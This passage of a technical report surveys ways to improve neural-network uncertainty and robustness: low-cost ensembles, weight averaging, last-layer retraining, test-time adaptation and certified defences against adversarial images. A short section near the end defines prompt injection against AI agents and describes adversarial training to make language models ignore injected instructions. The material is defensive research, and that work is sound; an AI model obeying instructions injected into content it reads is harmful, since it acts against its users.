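BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, even on corrupted images. Its results were close to a single model's, and it was no better at detecting unfamiliar images. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to training, because the members' own factors are small relative to the shared weights and the gradients from all members to those weights outweigh the differences between members.

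However, these were small networks with short training runs, and the original BatchEnsemble paper had reported stronger results with larger networks and longer training. Blørstad and colleagues also found that BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. In one experiment, they trained on California housing data without the most extreme values of two features, then tested on those values. Prediction error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, but rose to about 0.54 for a single model and for dropout sampling. BatchEnsemble's epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073, so its members disagreed more on unfamiliar data, though much less than the members of the deep ensemble, whose variance reached 0.386.

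The method's value therefore depends on the task and the training. Measuring disagreement on a few hundred inputs takes little effort, and a team should do it before paying for the extra passes. (Plex, which uses BatchEnsemble in much larger models, appears in a later section.)

### Several adapters on one model

A LoRA ensemble adds a different low-rank correction for each member to the same frozen weights:

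hₘ = Wx + BₘAₘx

The members start from different random values of A and reach different solutions in training. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results for any of these constructions. Its main tests used an image model with 87 million parameters. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with 16 members in every ensemble.

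| Method | Passes through the large model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fully tuned model | 1 | 76.6% | 14.5% | 1.18 |
| One LoRA adapter | 1 | 79.6% | 1.4% | 0.67 |
| Dropout sampling | 16 | 77.1% | 5.5% | 1.14 |
| BatchEnsemble | 16 | 68.8% | 10.2% | 1.09 |
| 16 fully tuned models | 16 | 79.8% | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| LoRA ensemble | 16 | 82.5% | 3.5% | 0.59 |

The LoRA ensemble beat 16 full copies on every measure, but much of its lead came from the adapter rather than from ensembling. A single adapter was nearly as accurate as the 16 copies and much better calibrated. Going from one adapter to 16 added 2.9 points of accuracy and lowered the NLL, but it raised the ECE because the averaged predictions were underconfident.

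Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration gap. At the best temperatures that Mühlematter and colleagues tried, the ECE was 1.8% for the LoRA ensemble and 1.9% for the 16 copies. The LoRA ensemble was still more accurate and had a lower NLL (0.56 against 0.72).

The 16 copies are also a weaker baseline than a deep ensemble trained from scratch would be. They all started from the same pretrained weights and stayed close to them, while the adapters moved in nearly unrelated directions. That difference probably explains the results on unfamiliar images. In distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers, the LoRA ensemble had an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.859 for one adapter, 0.748 for the 16 copies and 0.523, close to chance, for dropout sampling.

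On other tasks, the LoRA ensemble was not always more accurate than the ensemble of full copies. It scored 92.7% on the sentiment of film reviews, against 93.2% for full copies, and the two were level on environmental sounds. On photographs of skin lesions, the LoRA ensemble was more accurate with the 87-million-parameter model (88.0% against 85.8%), but full copies were more accurate with a 22-million-parameter model (91.5% against 90.4%), and their 91.5% was the highest accuracy on this task. Mühlematter and colleagues conclude that the advantage of LoRA ensembles grows with model size. But their largest model also divided images into coarser patches than the smaller ones did, so size was not the only difference. They did not test selective prediction.

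Sixteen adapters increased the parameter count by about 12%, and the ensemble needed about a ninth as much memory at inference as 16 full copies of the model. It processed a single image in 14.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.2 for one model and 83 for 16 copies run one after another. It was faster than the copies because its members ran in parallel on a GPU that a single image leaves mostly idle. In the sound experiment, memory limits forced the adapters to run one after another, and eight members took 73.9 milliseconds, longer than eight full copies (58.4). The adapters did not shorten training in the CIFAR-100 experiment, which took about half an hour per pass through the data for both kinds of ensemble.

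### Running the large model once

If an ensemble's members differ only near the output, the large model can compute their shared features once instead of once per member. The simplest version trains several output layers on the same frozen features. In the CIFAR-100 test, an ensemble of 16 such layers reached 73.4% accuracy, below that of the single tuned model.

Epistemic neural networks add a small network that takes a random input z, called the epistemic index:

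f(x, z) = base(x) + small(features of x, z)

Each draw of z gives a different prediction, and the spread across draws indicates epistemic uncertainty. The small network has a learned part and a frozen part with random weights. The learned part can cancel the frozen part's effect on the training data, but nothing forces it to do so far from that data, so the predictions there vary with z.

Mühlematter and colleagues tested a version in which each of the 16 members has its own small network. The layer sizes they give imply about half a million learned parameters per member. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 79.7%, almost as high as with 16 full copies. Calibration improved much less, with an ECE of 12.8% and an NLL of 1.02. For a team that runs temperature scaling anyway, this is a good result for one pass through the large model, although the base model also has to be tuned.

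The same approach works with language models that write long answers. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) attaches 16 LoRA adapters to the final layer of a language model and runs the shared layers once. This took 7.7% more run time and 16.8% more memory than a single model. The purpose was to guide exploration during reinforcement learning, such as the search for new molecules, rather than to attach confidence to answers. On the molecular tasks, the members' disagreement about a candidate's reward correlated almost perfectly with the squared error of their estimates. Whether disagreement would also reveal wrong answers to factual questions is untested.

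### A small partner model

Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, pair the large model with a much smaller one that has its own architecture and pretraining. A team tunes both on the task and adds their logits with two fitted weights:

combined logits = a · large + b · small

Fitting a and b to minimise the NLL on validation data takes seconds once the outputs are saved. If the small model is useless, the fit can set b close to zero.

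Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.3, and the large model's logit for "yes" is two higher than its logit for "no" on each of two yes-or-no questions. Its confidence in "yes" is 0.88 both times. If the small model's logit for "yes" is also two higher on the first question, the combined confidence is 0.93. If it is two lower on the second, the combined confidence is 0.80. Temperature scaling would give the same confidence for both questions.

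An image model with 89 million parameters can be paired with one that has 9 million. The small model adds about 10% to the parameters and 11% to the computation. It classifies 79.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.1% for the large model.

Zhou and colleagues paired four large image models with many smaller ones. When the smaller model added at least 10% to the computation, the pair was consistently more accurate than the large model alone. The AUROC for detecting errors improved even with the smallest partners. It rose by a similar amount when they kept the large model's answers and used the pair only for confidence, so the improvement was not just a result of better accuracy. Pairs could also answer more cases at a target accuracy of 98%.

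The ECE barely changed, because the team had already applied temperature scaling to the large models. Duos therefore improve ranking, which rescaling mostly doesn't change, with a fraction of the overhead of a second full model. The fitted weights are necessary, because averaging the two models equally made the pairs most unequal in size clearly worse than the large model alone.

All of these tests were on image classification. In principle, a team could also pair its own small model with a commercial service that returns log-probabilities for every option, since these work as well as logits, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

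### Diversity and the quality of members

Making members more different improves an ensemble only if the benefit from diversity grows by more than the members' average loss. If a change adds 0.03 to that benefit but raises the average loss by 0.05, the ensemble's loss rises by 0.02. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also describe a failure called learner collusion, in which members trained together learn to disagree in ways that don't help on new data.

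The simplest way to make a LoRA ensemble more diverse is to start the adapters from larger random values. Mühlematter and colleagues tested this with eight members on the skin-lesion photographs. They measured diversity as one minus the average correlation between the members' adapter weights.

| Scale of starting values | Diversity | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 85.4% | 0.405 |
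| 4 | 0.048 | 86.0% | 0.374 |
| 8 | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.354 |
| 20 | 0.304 | 88.2% | 0.345 |
| 40 | 0.511 | 88.2% | 0.344 |

The gains had nearly stopped by a scale of 20. On CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked at a scale of 15 and then fell slightly, and calibration also got worse.

Adapter rank is a less reliable control. A higher rank gives each member more capacity. This improved accuracy but worsened calibration on the skin-lesion photographs, while both improved on CIFAR-100 over the range tested. Very high ranks tend to make the members more alike again, because the adapters start to behave like full tuning. Mühlematter and colleagues suggest trying ranks from 4 to 64 on held-out data.

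Keeping the shared weights frozen matters more. On a large set of wildlife photographs, training them together with the adapters reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 49.3% to 44.0% and raised its ECE from 4.5% to 24.9%. The likely cause is the one suggested for BatchEnsemble, that updates to the shared weights wash out the differences between members. (A later section gives a law for how much diversity shared training removes.)

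Members can also train on different samples of the data. For each member, Menet and colleagues draw a random count for every training example from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. Each member therefore skips about 37% of the examples and counts some others more than once. Fredsgaard and Schmidt warn that such resampling often harms deep networks, because each member learns from less data. Random starting weights usually provide enough variety when the members train separately.

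*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Suteu and Şerban, 2026) presents a way to set an ensemble's diversity directly. The members share everything except their output layers and a scale between 0 and 1 for each feature in the normalisation layers, which keep activations in a standard range. A penalty during training controls how many members rely on each feature, from a single member to all of them. On CIFAR-100, moving between these extremes traded accuracy against calibration. The similarity of the members' scales correlated with the disagreement in their predictions, at about 0.85 in magnitude, so a team can monitor diversity without running the model.

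The members of these ensembles can weight features differently, but they all extract the same features. Suteu and Şerban use this to explain why their ensemble stays calibrated on corrupted images but is weaker at detecting unfamiliar ones. The same limit applies to methods that run the large model once and vary only the last layer.

However the ensemble is built, the team should tune it as a whole. Averaging well-calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble, so a temperature fitted to each member separately may be wrong for the average. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found clear benefits from using the ensemble's joint performance to choose the temperature and when to stop training. That requires validation examples that no member has trained on. To lose less training data, they give the members partly overlapping validation sets, so that each example is still unseen by several members.

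Zhou and colleagues note that fully tuned copies of one pretrained model are hard to diversify because they tend to end up with similar weights. But this similarity also makes it possible to average their weights instead of their predictions, which leaves only one model to run.

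## Weight averaging and partial retraining under distribution shift

Fine-tuning usually makes a pretrained model better at one task, but it can make the model worse on data that differ from the tuning examples. Early evidence came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. CLIP can classify photographs without fine-tuning ("zero-shot") by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on new ImageNet photographs rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on five shifted versions of the test fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

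In the same study, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. A team that validates only on in-distribution data will not notice this difference.

### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to do better on shifted data too, so a high score there may only reflect high accuracy in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure called effective robustness:

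ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy that standard models with an ordinary accuracy of x usually reach. Suppose that standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy reach 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% reach 80%. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy then has an effective robustness of +7 points. One with 90% and 76% has −4 points, even though it is slightly more accurate on the shifted data than the first model.

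A model that has become worse can also score well on this measure, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, which is how much an intervention changes accuracy under distribution shift. For example, models trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on difficult video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

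Across 204 ImageNet models, only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural distribution shifts, and not always. Zero-shot CLIP was the first model with a large robustness advantage on all the shifts in the CLIP experiments, so losing that advantage in fine-tuning mattered.

### Interpolating between the original and tuned weights

WiSE-FT, the remedy that Wortsman and colleagues proposed, has two steps. The team fine-tunes as usual, then mixes each tuned weight with the original one:

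θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the tuned ones. The result is one ordinary model that runs at the same speed as before. Trying another α takes no training, only another evaluation. For a LoRA adapter it is simpler still, because the adapter is the whole difference between θ₁ and θ₀, so the team just multiplies the adapter's output by α.

| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | New photographs (V2) | Art and other renditions (R) | Hard photographs (A) | Average of five shifts |
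|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| All layers tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| All layers tuned, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Last layer tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Last layer tuned, α = 0.5 | 83.7% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 79.7% | 75.9% |

With all layers tuned, the halfway model outperformed both of the models it averages on every measure in the table. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife cameras, interpolation raised the tuned model's accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered its accuracy on the target data by at most 0.3 points. Choosing the best α requires labelled examples of the shift, which teams often lack. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default, and in their main test the best single value was only 0.5 points better.

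When only the last layer changes, averaging the two models' weights gives the same logits as averaging their logits. Each model tends to be most confident where it is most accurate. On a drawing, the zero-shot model might score "dog" 4 logits above "cat" while the tuned model scores "cat" 1 logit above "dog", so the average scores "dog" 1.5 logits higher. On an ImageNet photograph, the tuned model usually has the larger margin, so the average makes the same prediction as the tuned model.

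### When a path of low loss exists

There is no such guarantee when all layers are tuned, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is always x. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order also outputs x. Both the input weights and the output weights are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second. They all average to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

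Averaging the weights of large networks trained from different random starting points typically produces a model that does no better than guessing. Fine-tuning starts from a shared point and usually makes small changes, so corresponding units keep similar roles. The two solutions can then lie in the same basin, joined by a straight path along which the loss stays low. In the CLIP tests, accuracy at every point on that path was at least as high as the linear interpolation between the accuracies at the two ends. Any team can check this by evaluating three or four values of α.

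High learning rates can move a model out of the low-loss basin. Wortsman and colleagues describe it as an open question why the loss along the path stays low for shifted data as well as for the target data.

### Model soups

A hyperparameter search leaves behind dozens of tuned models, and teams normally keep the best one and delete the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged their weights instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup is more selective:

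1. Sort the models by validation accuracy and start with the best.
2. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.
3. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

The table shows the results for 72 tuned copies of a smaller CLIP model, of which the greedy soup kept five.

| Method | Models to run | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1 | 80.38% | 47.83% |
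| Uniform soup | 1 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 1 | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of all models | 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | Several | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The soup performs nearly as well as an ensemble with a single pass through the network. It avoids extra training only if the team has already run the search. Training 72 models just to make a soup would be among the most compute-intensive methods in this report.

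For two models, an approximation shows when a soup should match the ensemble. Leaving out a temperature factor, it is

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½α(1 − α) · (−curvature + variance)

The curvature is the second derivative of the soup's loss along the line between the two models, and positive curvature favours the soup. The variance measures how unevenly the two models' logits differ across the classes to which the soup assigns substantial probability. Higher variance favours the ensemble, but the variance is small when the models are alike or the soup is confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences well once the team excluded models tuned at the highest learning rate.

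The greedy soup helped less with stronger models and on text. With 58 copies of ViT-G, a much larger image model, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94% and average accuracy under distribution shift from 84.38% to 85.02%. On four text classification tasks with BERT and T5, it added between 0 and 0.8 points. Unlike ensembles, soups did not improve calibration. Because a soup is a single model, it also has no members whose disagreement could indicate epistemic uncertainty.

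### Training the last layer first

Weight averaging repairs a model after fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced one source of the damage from fine-tuning to the new output layer, which normally starts from random or zero weights.

A small model shows the mechanism. It computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained feature weights, both equal to 1, and v is the output layer. The right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the features are already perfect and only v needs to change, to 2. Suppose that x₂ is zero in all the tuning data. If v starts at 0 and all the weights train together in small steps, v and b₁ both increase, to about 1.25 and 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model is right on the tuning data. But b₂ is still 1, so on new data where x₂ is not zero, the model multiplies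 x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2.

If v is trained alone first, it reaches 2, and full tuning then doesn't distort the features. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for two-layer linear models with perfect pretrained features. Under mild conditions, full tuning has some error on shifted data throughout training if the output layer starts out random, but none if that layer is fitted first.

The method therefore fits the last layer on frozen features, then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that layer. The first stage takes little compute. The ImageNet experiments halved the length of both stages so that total compute matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

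| Method | Accuracy on the tuning distribution | Average accuracy on ten shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Ordinary tuning still beat last-layer training on the two mildest shifts, where the new images closely resembled the old ones. On satellite images, training the last layer first scored 4.7 points lower than ordinary tuning on the tuning distribution, perhaps because the pretrained features were a poor fit for such images.

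There is stronger evidence that training the last layer first helps than there is for the proposed explanation of why. In the linear theory, fine-tuning does not change features for directions absent from the training data, but in a real network fine-tuned on animal photographs, the features of images from a shifted distribution moved 89% as far as those of images from the training distribution. Training the last layer first did reduce both changes by a factor of 17 to 19.

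### Which gains persist in newer models

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning still causes severe performance losses on shifted and zero-shot data. Weight interpolation still recovers some of this performance. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned a large CLIP-style model on 200 bird species using two methods. At α = 0.5, accuracy on a held-out bird dataset rose from 71.6% to 82.3% with one method and from 76.0% to 82.0% with the other, and target accuracy rose slightly. On a harder measure, the held-out gains were under 2 points. The test covered one model and one random seed.

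*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy under distribution shift than WiSE-FT or last-layer-first tuning. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) penalise a model during tuning for adding or removing meaningful features. They report results that match or exceed the best earlier ones on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Both methods need a new training run, while interpolation works on an already tuned model.

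For language models, the usual concern is losing existing skills rather than handling unfamiliar images, and the results vary far more. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) fine-tuned two models on narrow tasks, then averaged their scores on Chinese exams, school mathematics, MMLU and programming.

| Tuning task, followed by WiSE-FT | Llama3-8B, other skills | Qwen2-7B, other skills |
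|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.0% | 75.6% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 53.8% | 64.8% |
| WinoGrande (filling in a blank) | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 47.3% | 59.8% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 43.3% | 68.7% |
| WikiQA (does a sentence answer a question?) | 12.6% | 12.2% |

Without interpolation, tuning on RTE cut both averages to about 14%, with a programming score of exactly zero. This suggests the models had learned to answer everything with a short label rather than forgotten how to program. WiSE-FT recovered much of the loss while keeping RTE accuracy within 0.2 points of the fully tuned models.

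After fine-tuning on WikiQA, weight averaging recovered almost none of the model's other skills. The averaged models still scored about 96% on WikiQA, so the path between the original and fine-tuned weights had not crossed a region of high loss for that task. Low loss on one task along the path is little evidence of low loss on others, and a smaller α might have helped. Methods that restrict fine-tuning can also do better. CoFiTune, which trains only selected parts of the network, kept Llama's score on other skills at 61.8% after fine-tuning on RTE, with RTE accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.9% for WiSE-FT.

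*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) compared interpolation more fairly with a constraint during training, at equal levels of forgetting, and found that they performed about equally well on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The constrained models learned more by 0.006 to 0.008 nats, but the difference was not distinguishable from chance across three training runs. Interpolation had an advantage in this comparison because α was chosen on the test data.

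Fine-tuning sometimes causes no loss for weight averaging to repair. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a language model with 135 million parameters had a mean score of 41.41% on six tasks before tuning, 41.37% after tuning and 41.50% at the best α. Another α gave 41.33%, lower than both the original and tuned models, so these differences are probably noise. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports a sweep of five α values in speech recognition and describes it as insurance that wasn't needed.

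How much a model forgets depends on how it is tuned. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found little forgetting in most cases with about 100,000 training sentences and severe forgetting with 54 million, and larger models forgot less. Training only a small adapter does not by itself prevent forgetting. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), a model tuned with a LoRA adapter learned less than a fully tuned model from the same data and lost more on five unrelated benchmarks (6.0 points compared with 4.7).

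Interpolation is also useful for reasoning models. Long tuning on worked solutions makes a model's attempts at a problem more alike, so extra attempts help less. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) interpolated between late and earlier weights, which raised the share of competition problems the model solved at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning starting from the interpolated model then reached higher accuracy with less data.

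### Retraining only the last layer

A model can also fail on familiar-looking data because it relies on a cue that usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, a standard test of this, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a model on a version with no exceptions. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

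Deep feature reweighting corrects that layer:

1. Freeze the trained network and save its final activations for some held-out examples.
2. Keep equally many examples from each group, such as waterbirds on land.
3. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives unhelpful weights to zero.
4. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

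| Dataset and misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments toxicity: mention of an identity | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

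Average accuracy fell because the cue helps on data with the same imbalance as the training set. The method roughly matched the best alternative, which needs a group label for every training example, while using group labels only for the held-out examples. Fitting takes minutes on one graphics card, even for over a million images.

Later work suggested that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and found that the gain came from better balance. When they controlled the group proportions, retraining beat ordinary training only if the groups were more evenly represented in the held-out data.

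Some methods achieve that balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting weights each held-out example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original model assigned to the correct answer. Examples that break the pattern tend to have low p, so they get more weight. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.9.

A new last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by selecting features from all layers. Most of this evidence comes from ResNet-50 and BERT, so its relevance to current language models is largely conjecture.

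### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the model during use, without labels. *Tent* (2020) set the pattern by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over each batch of inputs. Tent updates only the scale a and shift b in the batch-normalisation layers, which turn each activation h into a(h − mean)/std + b (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023). The mean and standard deviation come from the current test batch, so a uniform change such as fog partly cancels out. The method needs access to the weights and a backward pass for every batch, and it makes each answer depend on earlier inputs.

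Small batches give poor estimates of the mean. The typical error is 0.1 standard deviations with 100 independent inputs, but 0.5 with four. A change in label proportions causes problems even in large batches. Suppose a feature averages 3 for dogs and 1 for cats. In a balanced batch the mean is 2, so subtracting it makes the average dog positive and the average cat negative. In a batch of only dogs the mean is 3, so subtracting it leaves the dogs averaging 0, and the feature no longer identifies them as dogs.

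Most transformers normalise within each input and avoid both problems, but they can still reach zero entropy by giving every input the same label with full confidence. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate and that adapting on high-entropy inputs can hurt. A later method, EATA, skips those inputs but still adapts on confident mistakes. Minimising entropy also raises confidence whether or not the answers improve, so a temperature or conformal threshold fitted before adaptation may no longer be valid.

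*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (Khan, Ramji and colleagues, 2026) adapts language models without gradient updates during use. A separate network takes the question as input and generates a LoRA adapter for it in one pass. Training that network took about 1.3 million examples, so the overhead moves from deployment to training. The main tests measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, not robustness to distribution shift.

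### Attaching a small robust module

In *Efficiently Robustify Pre-Trained Models*, Jain, Behl and colleagues (2023) freeze most of a large image model and train a small part of it to handle distorted images. The teacher is a much smaller model, which takes little compute to train on such images. The large model gets three output heads, one trained on clean images, one on distorted images and one on both. The clean head uses a copy of the original model as its teacher, so that it keeps the original model's behaviour.

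For each new image, the system runs the heads several times with dropout on. For each specialised head, it multiplies the spread of the predictions by their divergence from the combined head's predictions. It then uses the specialised head with the lower product. The divergence is included to detect when the clean head is confidently wrong on a distorted image.

On the large CLIP model, this gave an average accuracy of 75.6% over six shifts, against 75.0% for WiSE-FT with all layers tuned. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was lower, at 85.4% against 86.9%. The stronger argument for the module is its low computational overhead. Training took 750 milliseconds per image instead of 3,950, and inference needed 3% more computation. The module also kept the model more useful for other tasks, scoring 68.2% against 66.3% on a dataset of plants and animals.

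Tuning a small share of the parameters gives most of the benefit. In a ResNet-101, adjusting 5% of them raised accuracy on images with blur, noise, fog and similar corruptions from 39.2% to 52.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.1 points. Adjusting 30% raised accuracy on the corrupted images only to 57.5% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 points.

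## Defences against adversarial inputs that leave the model unchanged

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately changed to make a model fail, unlike an image degraded by accident through fog or camera blur. The attack turns an image x into x + δ. A common measure of the change δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each value lies between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, moves each value by about a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, note that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against changes of this size.

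Prompt injection is a major threat to AI agents that read text. The agent reads an email or web page that contains instructions and follows them, when it should treat them only as content.

### Why training on attacks costs so much

The standard remedy, adversarial training, looks for the weights θ that minimise the worst-case loss:

average over examples of max over δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Each step of adversarial training begins with a search for changes that fool the current model, and each step of the search runs the model again. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step search makes training on CIFAR-10 photographs take nine times as much computation. Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic images and classified 74% of attacked images correctly. They estimate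 that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics cards. People classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because some of the changed images no longer look like the objects named in their labels.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that extra compute improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

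The search for attacks is harder in text because words can't change by small amounts. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore injected instructions. This required generating and scoring 240 candidate attacks for each of 19,157 examples, or about 4.6 million in total. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics cards.

Adversarial training can take less compute if the attacks alter the model's internal representations of the text instead of its words. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes this as orders of magnitude more efficient, but Chen and colleagues did not find a version of it effective against injected instructions. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step search for such attacks still uses about two thirds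 of the training compute. Their shortcuts for text classifiers cut the compute per step by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness.

Teams can also reuse attacks they have already found. Chen and colleagues used saved attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took 56 GPU-hours, compared with 288 for the much smaller Llama model. This still produces a new model and requires access to the weights.

### Randomised smoothing

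Randomised smoothing moves the work from training to inference. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the original classifier and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the result can withstand. Their procedure has three steps:

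1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies, count how often that class appears, and compute a lower bound p on its true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. No attack can alter the smoothed prediction with a change shorter than 0.64.

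The proof works because changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the change is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes have to stay the same. The classifier that loses the most votes is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that classifier, the majority's share falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.4 can reduce a share of 0.9 to 0.68 at worst, and a change of 0.64 can reduce it to 0.5, where the majority disappears. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. It guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but not that the prediction is right.

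Large radii need very many copies. If all 100 copies agree, the 99.9% bound on p is only 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.9, so a thousand times as much computation makes the largest possible radius about 2.5 times as large.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify an ImageNet photograph. A smoothed prediction without a certified radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the photograph, but the method abstained on 12% of images because no class was clearly ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

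Noise also reduces accuracy on unchanged images. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unchanged photographs correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified to a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1, it could certify some images to a radius of 3, but its accuracy on unchanged photographs was only 44%.

### Adding a denoiser to an unmodified classifier

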